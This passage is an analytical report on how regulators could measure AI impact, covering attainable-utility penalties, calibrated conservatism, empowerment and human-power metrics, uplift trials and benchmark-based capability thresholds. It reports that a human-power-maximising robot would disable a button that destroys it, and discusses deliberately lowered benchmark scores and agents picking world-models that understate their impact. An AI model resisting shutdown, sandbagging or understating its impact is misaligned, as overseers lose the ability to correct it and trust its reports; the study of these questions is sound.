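Like the pallet example, the last column shows a weakness of using the starting state as a baseline. On the three boards where little changed by itself, penalizing any change from the starting state protected the green cells well, sometimes better than AUP. When new cells kept appearing, the agent was penalized for changes it had not made, and it wandered without completing its task. A pre-AI baseline fixed at a past year could have a similar problem in a field that is changing quickly for reasons other than AI.

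AUP's results varied a lot. A separate set of runs on the first task, with the same default settings, gave 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward with just over half of its side effects, rather than 28%. Turner and colleagues also found that performance depended on which boards the program happened to generate. They tested the agents only on the boards used in training, and side effects tended to increase as they trained agents on more boards.

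In SafeLife, four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one. This surprised Turner and colleagues, because more goals should have given a broader measure of impact and had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. They could not explain the result. When they raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

For a regulator, the most important limitation may be that nobody calculated true attainable utility in SafeLife. The definition requires the best possible result, but the researchers used a network's estimate of it. They found that more complicated auxiliary goals were harder to learn and tended to go with more side effects. Any measurement of what people could do with an AI system would also depend on how accurately their best plan was estimated.

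### Setting λ from a target

Later work has kept parts of AUP and changed others. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects, a choice that failed the Correction gridworld. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts λ automatically until bad outcomes occur at a rate chosen in advance.

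They replace the Q-values with scores from any source, such as a smaller language model asked to judge each option. The penalty is the total difference between an option's scores and those of a cautious baseline option, and the system picks the option with the highest value after subtracting λ times the penalty. There is no scale term, because λ will adjust anyway. After each choice, λ changes as follows:

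new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the outcome was bad and 0 if it was good, α is the target rate, and η controls the size of each adjustment. Suppose η is 0.3 and the target is 10%. A bad outcome raises λ by 0.27 and a good one lowers it by 0.03, so nine good outcomes cancel one bad one. λ therefore settles around a level where one outcome in ten is bad.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on how far the average can exceed the target. If λ starts at λ₀ and the system always picks the baseline once λ reaches some level L, then after n choices the excess is at most ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/n. With λ₀ = 0, η = 0.3 and an invented L of 3, the limit is 11/n, or about 3.7 percentage points after 300 choices and 0.4 after 3,000. The proof assumes that the baseline option never causes a loss.

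In one experiment, the system chose among three candidate fixes for each of 300 software problems, and a choice counted as bad if the fix had a fault the researchers already knew about. With target rates for bad choices of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the measured rates were 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0%. At the 5% target, the chosen fixes solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% when there was no penalty and 12.0% when the system always picked the baseline.

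The experiments also used text-based adventure games in which some actions are unethical. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without the penalty. In a second game it earned about a fifth less, so the penalty can reduce reward. A language model classified actions as violations, so these rates are only as accurate as its classifications.

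With a target of 10% on the software problems, four ways of choosing the baseline option gave rates of bad outcomes between 9.8% and 11.1%, so the choice of baseline seemed to matter much less here than in the gridworlds. This is expected, because the system keeps adjusting λ until it reaches the target. The comparison covers only the rate of bad outcomes, and the baseline can still affect which fixes the system picks and how many problems it solves. The important choices are now the target and the definition of a bad outcome.

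Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ, using real Q-values, on a 10-by-12 grid where an agent tries to reach a goal without harming animals. Animals are common in summer and rare in winter. In a 70-step winter example, the fixed-λ agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the adjusting agent waited for at most 12 and visited 36. The adjusting agent also did almost three times as much harm, 55 against 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because there was less harm to do in each square, but someone who cared mainly about the animals could disagree. Over longer runs in which both agents caused harm on about 22.5% to 23% of steps, the adjusting agent earned more reward, 70 against 62. A fixed λ should do badly in this world because they designed it to change with the seasons.

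This approach could suit a rule about frequent, minor harms that someone reliably records. It is much less suitable for a rule about biological weapons, because λ rises only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say that the approach is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and that in many real settings reliable information about losses arrives only occasionally.

### From simulated worlds to language models

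None of these experiments calculates attainable utility for a deployed language model. Overman and Bayati use language models, but their scores are opinions about a proposed action and don't measure what anyone could achieve after it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP to an assistant that sees only part of its situation, as any real system does, but the extension is theoretical.

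Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) come closest to measuring attainable utility. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, they estimate a different quantity, empowerment, which is roughly how much you can infer from an agent's actions about the state the world ends up in. An agent shut in a corner has little empowerment because it ends up in much the same place whatever it does. Unlike attainable utility, empowerment can be estimated without listing goals. In small text-based games, where the researchers could also calculate the true value, their estimates had a rank correlation with it of 0.80 to 0.94. They also tested agents that browse the web and use software tools, and found that empowerment strongly correlated with average task performance.

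That is encouraging for anyone who wants a general measure of what a language model agent can do, but it would not be enough for an impact-based rule. Song and colleagues measure an agent's influence when it behaves normally, while attainable utility is the best it could do. Influence also differs from the ability to achieve goals, and Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how one encodes the agent's actions.

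Both quantities also describe the agent's own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. In the gridworlds, the person in the agent's path mattered only because removing them changed what the agent could do. To calculate attainable utility for a hospital's patients, a regulator would have to know what each patient could achieve with and without the model. For a whole society, the regulator would also have to know how millions of people respond to one another, since what a criminal can achieve with a new model depends on what hospitals do with it.

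## A test of attainable utility that a regulator could run

Since nobody can work out what everyone in a society could achieve with a new model, a regulator could choose one group of people and a few tasks, and measure how much more often those people succeed when they have the model. No law prescribes a test like this. The hypothetical version below adapts the AUP formula to people and uses invented success rates.

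### Six choices

The regulator would have to:

1. Choose whose attainable utility counts. AUP measures the AI system's own, but the regulator could instead measure that of its users or of third parties, such as the hospitals a user might attack.
2. Choose the goals and how much weight each one gets. A goal is now a task that a tester can mark as done or not done, such as getting into a practice network within a week.
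3. Estimate how often people succeed at each task. The success rate takes the place of the Q-value.
4. Choose a baseline, such as the same people without AI or with the best model already on the market.
5. Choose a deviation measure. This settles whether losses count as well as gains, and whether a change is in percentage points or relative to the baseline.
6. Set a threshold.

If the regulator stays as close to AUP as possible, the measure is

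Impact = Σᵢ wᵢ |newᵢ − baselineᵢ| / Σᵢ wᵢ baselineᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of task i and the other terms are success rates. The top half is AUP's penalty and the bottom half is its scale term. Success rates always run from 0 to 1, so nobody can change the result by rewriting the rewards in different units, as a designer can with Q-values. The weights are still up to the regulator.

### Four tasks and two baselines

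Suppose the regulator measures ordinary users on four tasks with equal weights.

| Task | Without AI | With the best existing model | With the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write secure software | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Diagnose a plant disease | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Break into a network | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Commit fraud | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.62 | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The new model raises the total by 1.14 (184%) from the no-AI baseline of 0.62, and by 0.26 (17%) from the best existing model's total of 1.50. If the threshold is 50%, the new model meets the trigger only when compared with no AI.

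The baseline determines both the size of the rise and the total the regulator divides it by. If the regulator measured the rise from the existing model but still divided by the no-AI total, the result would be 42%, which is still below the threshold but much closer to it than 17%.

The regulator could also look at network intrusion alone, since that is the ability it is most worried about.

| Rule | Compared with no AI | Compared with the best existing model |
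|---|---|---|
| All four tasks, threshold of 50% | 184%, met | 17%, not met |
| Intrusion only, threshold of 50% | 700%, met | 60%, met |
| Intrusion only, threshold of 10 percentage points | 14 points, met | 6 points, not met |

The choice of baseline matters for intrusion when the threshold is in percentage points, but not when it is relative. Laws and company frameworks differ on which of the two baselines to use.

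The change can reasonably be expressed in either relative terms or percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both 100% in relative terms, but the second creates twenty times as many additional successes. Percentage points reflect this difference, so they make sense when each person tries once. But a criminal who can easily keep trying cares more about how long it takes to succeed. At a success rate of 2%, a successful break-in takes 50 attempts on average. At 10% it takes 10, and at 16% about 6. The rise from 2% to 10% therefore saves the criminal 40 attempts, while an equal rise from 80% to 88% would save almost none.

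### Useful abilities and convenient goals

Of the total rise of 1.14 over the no-AI baseline, 0.75 comes from secure software and plant diagnosis. Most of the impact the test measures is therefore something people would want.

This could lead to silly decisions. Suppose a company releases an app that raises success at plant diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.65 and does nothing else. Its impact is 0.35 divided by 0.62, or 56%, so it meets the trigger and gets an outside audit. Another company releases a tool that raises success at network intrusion from 0.02 to 0.16 and does nothing else. Its impact is only 23%, so it isn't audited.

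AUP counts gains because an agent that becomes more capable may be harder to switch off, but that concern doesn't apply to gardeners. Naiff and Goel criticize measures such as attainable utility for mixing up impact with usefulness. They suggest treating the two separately and looking for a good trade-off between them, as investors do with risk and return.

A regulator could do something similar by counting only harmful tasks toward the trigger and considering useful ones when it decides what the developer must do next. The gardening app would then not meet the trigger. For intrusion and fraud together, the rise is 325% over the no-AI baseline and 28% over the existing model. The regulator would have to sort tasks into harmful and useful, which is awkward when finding a security hole is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it.

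The result also depends on how many tasks are on the list. Suppose the developer persuades the regulator to add two everyday tasks, such as boiling an egg and posting a letter, at which people succeed 95% of the time with or without AI. The rise over the no-AI baseline is still 1.14, but the baseline total is now 2.52, so the impact falls from 184% to 45%. The model no longer meets the trigger, although it is as good at breaking into networks as before. Changing to percentage points wouldn't solve this, since the average rise would also drop, from 28.5 points to 19.

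A regulator could prevent this by using the largest change on any single task instead of the total. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal of this general type by Armstrong and Levinstein, which tracks billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. An action can be scored by the largest expected departure from the baseline on any of these facts. Under this measure, adding egg-boiling to the list can't hide a large change on another task. But the largest change can grow and never shrink as the list gets longer, so with enough tasks almost any useful model would meet the trigger, and whoever writes the list still has a great deal of power over the result, as they would if the regulator used the total.

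### Whose attainable utility counts

The AI system's own abilities are the easiest to test, because testers can run a model thousands of times without recruiting anyone. They may not even need a list of tasks, since Song and colleagues estimate an agent's empowerment using only records of what it observed and did. But a regulator worried about misuse wants to know what a criminal could do with the model. A model that can't break into a network by itself might still help a novice find where to look.

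The four-task test measures users, so it leaves out the people they harm. To include a hospital, the regulator could measure its chance of getting through the year without a break-in. Suppose ten novices each attack the hospital once, their chances of success are independent, and its defences stay the same. Without AI, each attack has a 2% chance of success, so the hospital's chance of avoiding a break-in is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. That chance falls to 35% if the attackers have the best existing model and to 17% if they have the new one.

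The new model therefore reduces the hospital's attainable utility by 64 percentage points compared with no AI and by 17 compared with the existing model. Both losses exceed a threshold of 10 points, whereas the attacker's gain exceeded it under only one baseline, so measuring the victim instead of the attacker changes one of the two verdicts.

Now suppose there are a hundred attacks. The hospital's chance of escaping is about 13% without AI and almost zero with either model. The new model appears to do no additional harm, because the old one had already reduced that chance to almost zero. A measure of losses can stop working when things are already very bad, which is when a regulator might most want it.

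The number of attacks matters so much that a test of third parties begins to resemble an estimate of risk, and it requires the same facts about criminals. The regulator would also have to account for the hospital's response, since a security team that uses the new model to fix security holes before attackers exploit them might leave the hospital safer than it is today.

Even within one group, the average can rise while some people lose. Suppose the developer withdraws its old model when it releases the new one, and the average success rate for plant diagnosis rises from 0.60 to 0.65. Two-thirds of users could have risen to 0.75, perhaps because they write in English, while the other third fell to 0.45. If the regulator averages across users and then measures the change, the impact is 5 points. If it measures the size of each subgroup's change and then averages, the impact is 15 points. The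 AUP formula has only one agent, so it doesn't specify which order to use.

Simulations suggest that losses to third parties could be common even when nobody intends harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an AI assistant that helps one person while a bystander shares the same space. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

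In their gridworlds, a user and a bystander walk to goal squares while the assistant moves boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment. They then measured the bystander's empowerment and compared it with what it would be under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The loss to the bystander is

Loss = bystander's empowerment with the reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

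added up over the whole run, with later steps counting for less. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts.

These percentages show how often bystanders lose, not how much, because the definition counts any loss above zero. The baseline, an assistant that moves boxes at random, is also an odd one for a regulator. It is different from having no assistant, and no one would judge a new medical model against one that gives random answers.

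Yang and colleagues also found that the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same layouts, and that more capable assistants did not always disempower bystanders more. If this holds outside gridworlds, a regulator couldn't predict the harm to bystanders from a capability test alone and would also have to know what the developer had trained the system to do.

### What testers can observe

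Attainable utility is the best someone could do, but a tester sees only what people actually did. One success proves that a task is possible, but even after a hundred failures, other people might succeed, or the same people might with more time or better tools. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance, including by choosing its prompts and tools. Song and colleagues found that an agent's measured empowerment varies with its prompts, memory length and use of step-by-step reasoning.

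This error affects every column of the four-task table, but probably not equally. People have had time to learn the best existing model but not the new one. Suppose users with six months' practice would break into a network 25% of the time with the new model, rather than 16%, while their rate with the familiar model stayed at 10%. The true rise would be 15 points, but the test would have measured a rise of 6.

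Small samples are another problem for real uplift trials. If 100 people try the intrusion task with each model, and 10 succeed with the old one and 16 with the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 15 points, so the test can't show whether the rise exceeds 10 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would be about 3 to 9 points, which is precise enough, but few regulators could recruit 2,000 people for one task on one model.

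Relative changes are especially unstable when the baseline is close to zero. Without AI, about 2 people in 100 succeed at intrusion. If by chance only 1 succeeds, a rise to 16% is a 1,500% increase, and if 4 succeed, it is a 300% increase. In percentage points, the increases are 15 and 12.

Models that score close to the threshold need more testing than those far from it. Naiff and Goel point out that an impact measure has to be accurate mainly in the region the designer considers acceptable, since exactly how far an action exceeds the limit matters less. Similarly, a model that scores 184% against a threshold of 50% would still be over the threshold if the test had overstated its impact threefold.

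For these cases, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends a margin of safety wide enough to cover uncertainty in the estimates. If the regulator believes that a rise of 10 points is dangerous and that tests find only about half of the true rise, it should set the threshold at 5 measured points. The new model's 6-point rise over the existing one would then exceed the threshold. The regulator has less reason to add a margin when it compares the model with no AI, because the measured rise of 14 points is already above 10.

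The estimate also depends on who chooses the assumptions behind it. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent that calculates its own impact has an incentive to adopt a picture of the world in which that impact is small. A developer has the same incentive when it decides which users, prompts and practice times are realistic.

### Measuring human power directly

A regulator could try to measure how much people are able to do in general, instead of choosing a few tasks. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a metric for this in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They designed it as an objective for an AI agent, which would try to increase human power without guessing what anyone wants.

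They begin with a large set of possible goals, each of which is a condition that someone might want the world to satisfy. For each goal, they calculate the probability that a person with that goal would achieve it, given a model of how people behave. The person's power is then

Power = log₂ Σ (probability of achieving each goal)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, and usually 2. The answer is in bits. Someone who can choose any of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits of power, because 2³ = 8.

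Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes that can be reached reliably. A choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2 and a power of 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in total, gives a sum of 4 × (½)² = 1 and a power of 0 bits.

Unlike attainable utility, this metric doesn't assume that people make the best possible choice. Heitzig and Potham model people as making mistakes, and as making more of them when there are more options to consider. Suppose each option leads to a different goal and β measures how well the person chooses. The number of options that gives the person the most power is about

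(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options, which give 2.4 bits. A hundred options would give only 1.5 bits, because the person would pick the wrong one so often. A perfect chooser would have 4.2 bits with 19 options and 6.6 with a hundred. A regulator that used this approach would need a good model of human error instead of having to find anyone's best possible performance, but the model may be no easier to get.

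The method of combining values across people is designed to stop large gains for some from hiding severe losses for others. In its simplest version, each person contributes −1/X, where X is the sum inside the logarithm. Suppose two people have two certain options each. The total is −½ − ½ = −1. If an AI leaves one person with only one option, that person alone contributes −1, so the total is below −1 however many options the other person gains. With three people, the other two can make up for the loss, for example if each goes from two options to four.

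*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar metric from a list of axioms, one of which requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged. The metric has a parameter, ξ, that sets how strongly it protects the weakest. If everyone starts with two certain options, no gain to 2^ξ − 1 other people can make up for taking away one person's choice. With ξ = 1 this means one other person, and with ξ = 3 it means seven. The axioms narrow down the formula, but someone still has to choose ξ, which is a decision about fairness.

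The experimental evidence is thin. In the 2025 paper, one robot and one human share a small gridworld in which a locked door blocks the human's way. Every open square counts as a possible goal, and the robot doesn't know which one the human wants. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the metric can produce helpful behaviour when the human needs a door opened. The experiment had only one human, so it couldn't test the protection against inequality, and Heitzig and Potham don't report a comparison with a robot trained another way. The 2026 paper has proofs and worked cases, and leaves experiments for a companion paper.

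Small modelling choices can change how a robot behaves. In one worked example, a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time orders a robot to do one of two things, and the robot decides how often to ask for confirmation. It asks twice under the 2025 formula but only once under the 2026 formula, which also accounts for how long a successful order takes.

Both papers also find that the robot would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroys it. The robot helps people achieve their goals, so its permanent loss would reduce their power. A regulator that used human power as its measure could have the same difficulty with a recall, because withdrawing a model that hospitals depended on would count as a loss of ability, even if the model were dangerous.

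The metric would also be poor at detecting the danger in the four-task example. The formula squares the new model's 0.16 success rate for intrusion to get 0.0256, which is less than 3% of the total for all four tasks, compared with 9% in the original test. Favoring reliability makes sense for someone planning their life, but it gives almost no weight to an ability that works one time in six, which can be enough for a criminal. The formula also treats breaking into a hospital as a goal like any other, so the harm appears only if the regulator also measures the hospital's power.

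These metrics measure a level of power, so a regulator would still have to choose a baseline and a threshold for changes in it. The 2026 paper mentions the possibility of forbidding the AI from letting long-term human power fall below its starting level. Heitzig and Potham note that this rule may be impossible to satisfy. The rule would also have the usual weakness of a starting-state baseline, because human power might fall for reasons unrelated to the AI.

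Even if the set of goals is very large, someone still has to choose them. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of possible goals, or a flaw in the AI's model of the world, could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate results, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. They also suggest that one could weight the goals by how likely people are to have them. This would make the metric more realistic but give even less weight to the rare person who wants to attack a hospital.

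## Capability thresholds built from benchmark scores

A regulator that can't recruit thousands of people for a trial could test the model without human users. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can mark, so testers can run a model through several in a few days. The scores don't measure what people can do with the model, but collecting them is much cheaper than running a trial, and most developers already do it.

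*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows how to turn such scores into a threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act mentions benchmarks as a way to check this but doesn't name any. The proposal is not in force and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

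### From four benchmarks to one score

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks and work through an example with four of them:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels in a collection of maths problems.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.

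The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can work as an agent on software faults and machine-learning projects.

They ran 33 models on the four benchmarks and then did the following:

1. They standardised the scores on each benchmark, by subtracting the mean and dividing by a measure of how widely the models' scores vary.
2. They found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model.
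3. They calculated this weighted sum for every model.
4. They chose a reference model and used its result as the threshold.

A single number can work because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the table, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The next two account for 18% and 6%.

The first three steps reduce to one formula. The regulator multiplies each benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 1, by a fixed weight, adds up the four results and subtracts 5.25. A model with average results on all four benchmarks scores about 0. The reference model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024:

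| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 |

The last column adds up to 6.23, so GPT-4o's score is 6.23 − 5.25 = 0.98.

Hobbhahn and colleagues give 0.99, because they calculated it before rounding the weights.

A point on GPQA-diamond adds more than a point on HumanEval, mainly because models' scores vary less on GPQA-diamond. Once the scores are standardised, the four benchmarks count almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version that puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. They think it loses very little accuracy, and it would be far easier to explain to a company that had crossed the threshold.

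Neither version measures danger. None of the four benchmarks involves breaking into a network, so a model trained mainly for hacking could have a low score. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025) proposes combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks for particular harms, such as cyberattacks. Only models that exceed the capability threshold, or that developers intend for high-risk uses, would need the more expensive safety tests. The high-risk criterion would cover a specialised hacking model that scored below the threshold, but only if its developer disclosed the intended use.

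### How close the line is

Here are eight of the 33 models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.827 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 |
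| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.632 | 0.444 | 0.521 | 0.878 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.523 |

Mistral Large misses the threshold by 0.051. Four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions, would have put it above the threshold. It also did better than GPT-4o at maths, so a regulator that gave maths more weight could easily have reversed their order.

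With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models meet the threshold, including GPT-4o. With Mistral Large as the reference, ten do, and with o1-preview only two do. The statistics can be used to rank models, but someone still has to choose where in the ranking the duties should begin. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority and call their own choice of GPT-4o arbitrary. By July 2025 they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference.

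Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the order of the models changes when the data change. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. The 33 models form 528 pairs. When the researchers added random errors to every benchmark score, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, tau was 0.97, so about 9 pairs swapped. Removing any one benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93, or 18 to 23 swapped pairs. Even when they removed 30 of the 33 models at random, tau averaged 0.81. They describe these tests as preliminary but consider the method robust enough for practical purposes.

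That is good evidence about the list as a whole. But a threshold depends on the few pairs that include the reference model, and their order can be much less stable. Errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark give a model's total a standard deviation of about 0.13, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. If the errors are independent, these two models would swap places about 39% of the time. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider errors of this size large. With errors of 1 point, the models would swap about 24% of the time, but a company whose duties depended on the result would probably still object.

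The table also contains some clearly wrong results. An old Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) is listed at 73% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview, but at 8% on MMLU-Pro. These errors may come from the statistical estimates that Hobbhahn and colleagues used to fill a few gaps in the table. The researchers describe the example as a proof of concept with known failures. A regulator would have to remove such errors, because every row affects the mean, the spread and therefore the weights.

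### Compute can give the opposite answer

The AI Act already presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). For two models in the table, this test and the benchmark score give different results.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

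| Model | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Benchmark score | At or above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 0.523 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | 1.827 | Yes |

DeepSeek used less than a tenth of Meta's compute and scored higher on all four benchmarks. The opposite verdicts depend on using GPT-4o as the reference, since neither model would reach the threshold if the reference were o1-preview. But DeepSeek-V3 ranks above Llama on the benchmarks whatever the reference, while Llama ranks far above DeepSeek-V3 on compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that capability depends greatly on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations doesn't include.

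The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute as an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but the most suitable one for now, partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The guidelines let a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP use benchmark results to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. Meta could in principle make that argument for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek would have no reason to argue that DeepSeek-V3, which is below the threshold, is among the most advanced, so the Commission would have to designate that model on its own initiative.

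This threshold also goes out of date. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that developers can make up for less training by having a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴. The figures are illustrative, but the three highest scores in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table all belong to OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. Benchmarks can detect this improvement if testers give the model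 enough time to reason.

### Low scores, accidental and deliberate

DeepSeek built the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek-V3, but R1 scored −2.658, third from the bottom. It kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next stage would exclude models that score below 40% on GPQA-diamond or below 45% on MATH-level-5, and only the remaining models would take the other benchmarks. These percentages are illustrative, and they would have excluded none of the nine models that reached the GPT-4o line. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro in a faulty test, so an authority using these stages would have excluded it without testing it further.

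A developer could also lower a model's score on purpose, by training it to do badly on these benchmarks or by testing it in a way that doesn't show its full ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and look for violations with statistical analysis and reports from whistleblowers. They would also specify the test procedure in detail. If the regulator followed the developer's stated method and got a much better result, the regulator's result would count.

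They also expect reputation to help, since customers see the same benchmarks and a low score makes a model look weak. That should deter a developer from making an excellent model look poor, but it would do less to deter one whose model is just over the threshold, because the model would only have to miss a few more questions. Few customers would notice a drop of two percentage points on GPQA-diamond, but with the example's weights it lowers the total by 0.065, which is more than the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

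Hidden test questions would make this harder, and Hobbhahn and colleagues mention them as an option. But they also want developers to be able to test their own models, which requires public questions. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to use the public set and for the regulator to check models near the threshold with a private one.

### Benchmarks that wear out

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the test procedures every six months. Since the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, they expect the threshold to rise as models improve, and models that fall below it could leave the category. A model that left would be just as useful to a criminal as before. Although a threshold that rises with the most advanced models suits a rule about those models, it is a poor fit for a rule about how much any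 model lets people do.

Benchmarks need replacing because they become saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. Of their four benchmarks, they considered HumanEval plausibly saturated by May 2025 and MMLU-Pro possibly close to it.

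The formula's maximum score is 4.90, which requires perfect results on all four benchmarks. A model with 95% on every benchmark scores 4.39, and one with 98% scores 4.70. That difference is smaller than the one between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, even though the 98% model makes less than half as many mistakes as the 95% model.

By 2026 the leading models could solve problems much harder than those in MATH-level-5. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and that the benchmark's organisation had declared the tier saturated. MATH-level-5 can probably no longer distinguish between such models.

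SWE-bench Verified, which was supposed to make the basket harder, has a different problem, which is that some of its tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had such tests, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote a correct solution every time might score only 84%. A strict one-point rule would then never count the benchmark as saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues let the regulator lower the ceiling when some questions are faulty, but someone has to find the faults first. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores.

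Updating thresholds every six months may be too slow. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI models scored around half a percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 62.7%. A threshold based on this benchmark could have gone from being out of reach to being nearly useless between two scheduled reviews.

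After each replacement, a total of 0.99 on the old basket also can't be compared with totals on the new one, so the regulator has to test the reference model again and recalculate the weights. The regulator can't tell from the totals alone whether a higher threshold reflects better models or just different questions.

### One model, several scores

The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes a task to a model and carries out its moves. The standard harness is the same for every developer, while the other uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

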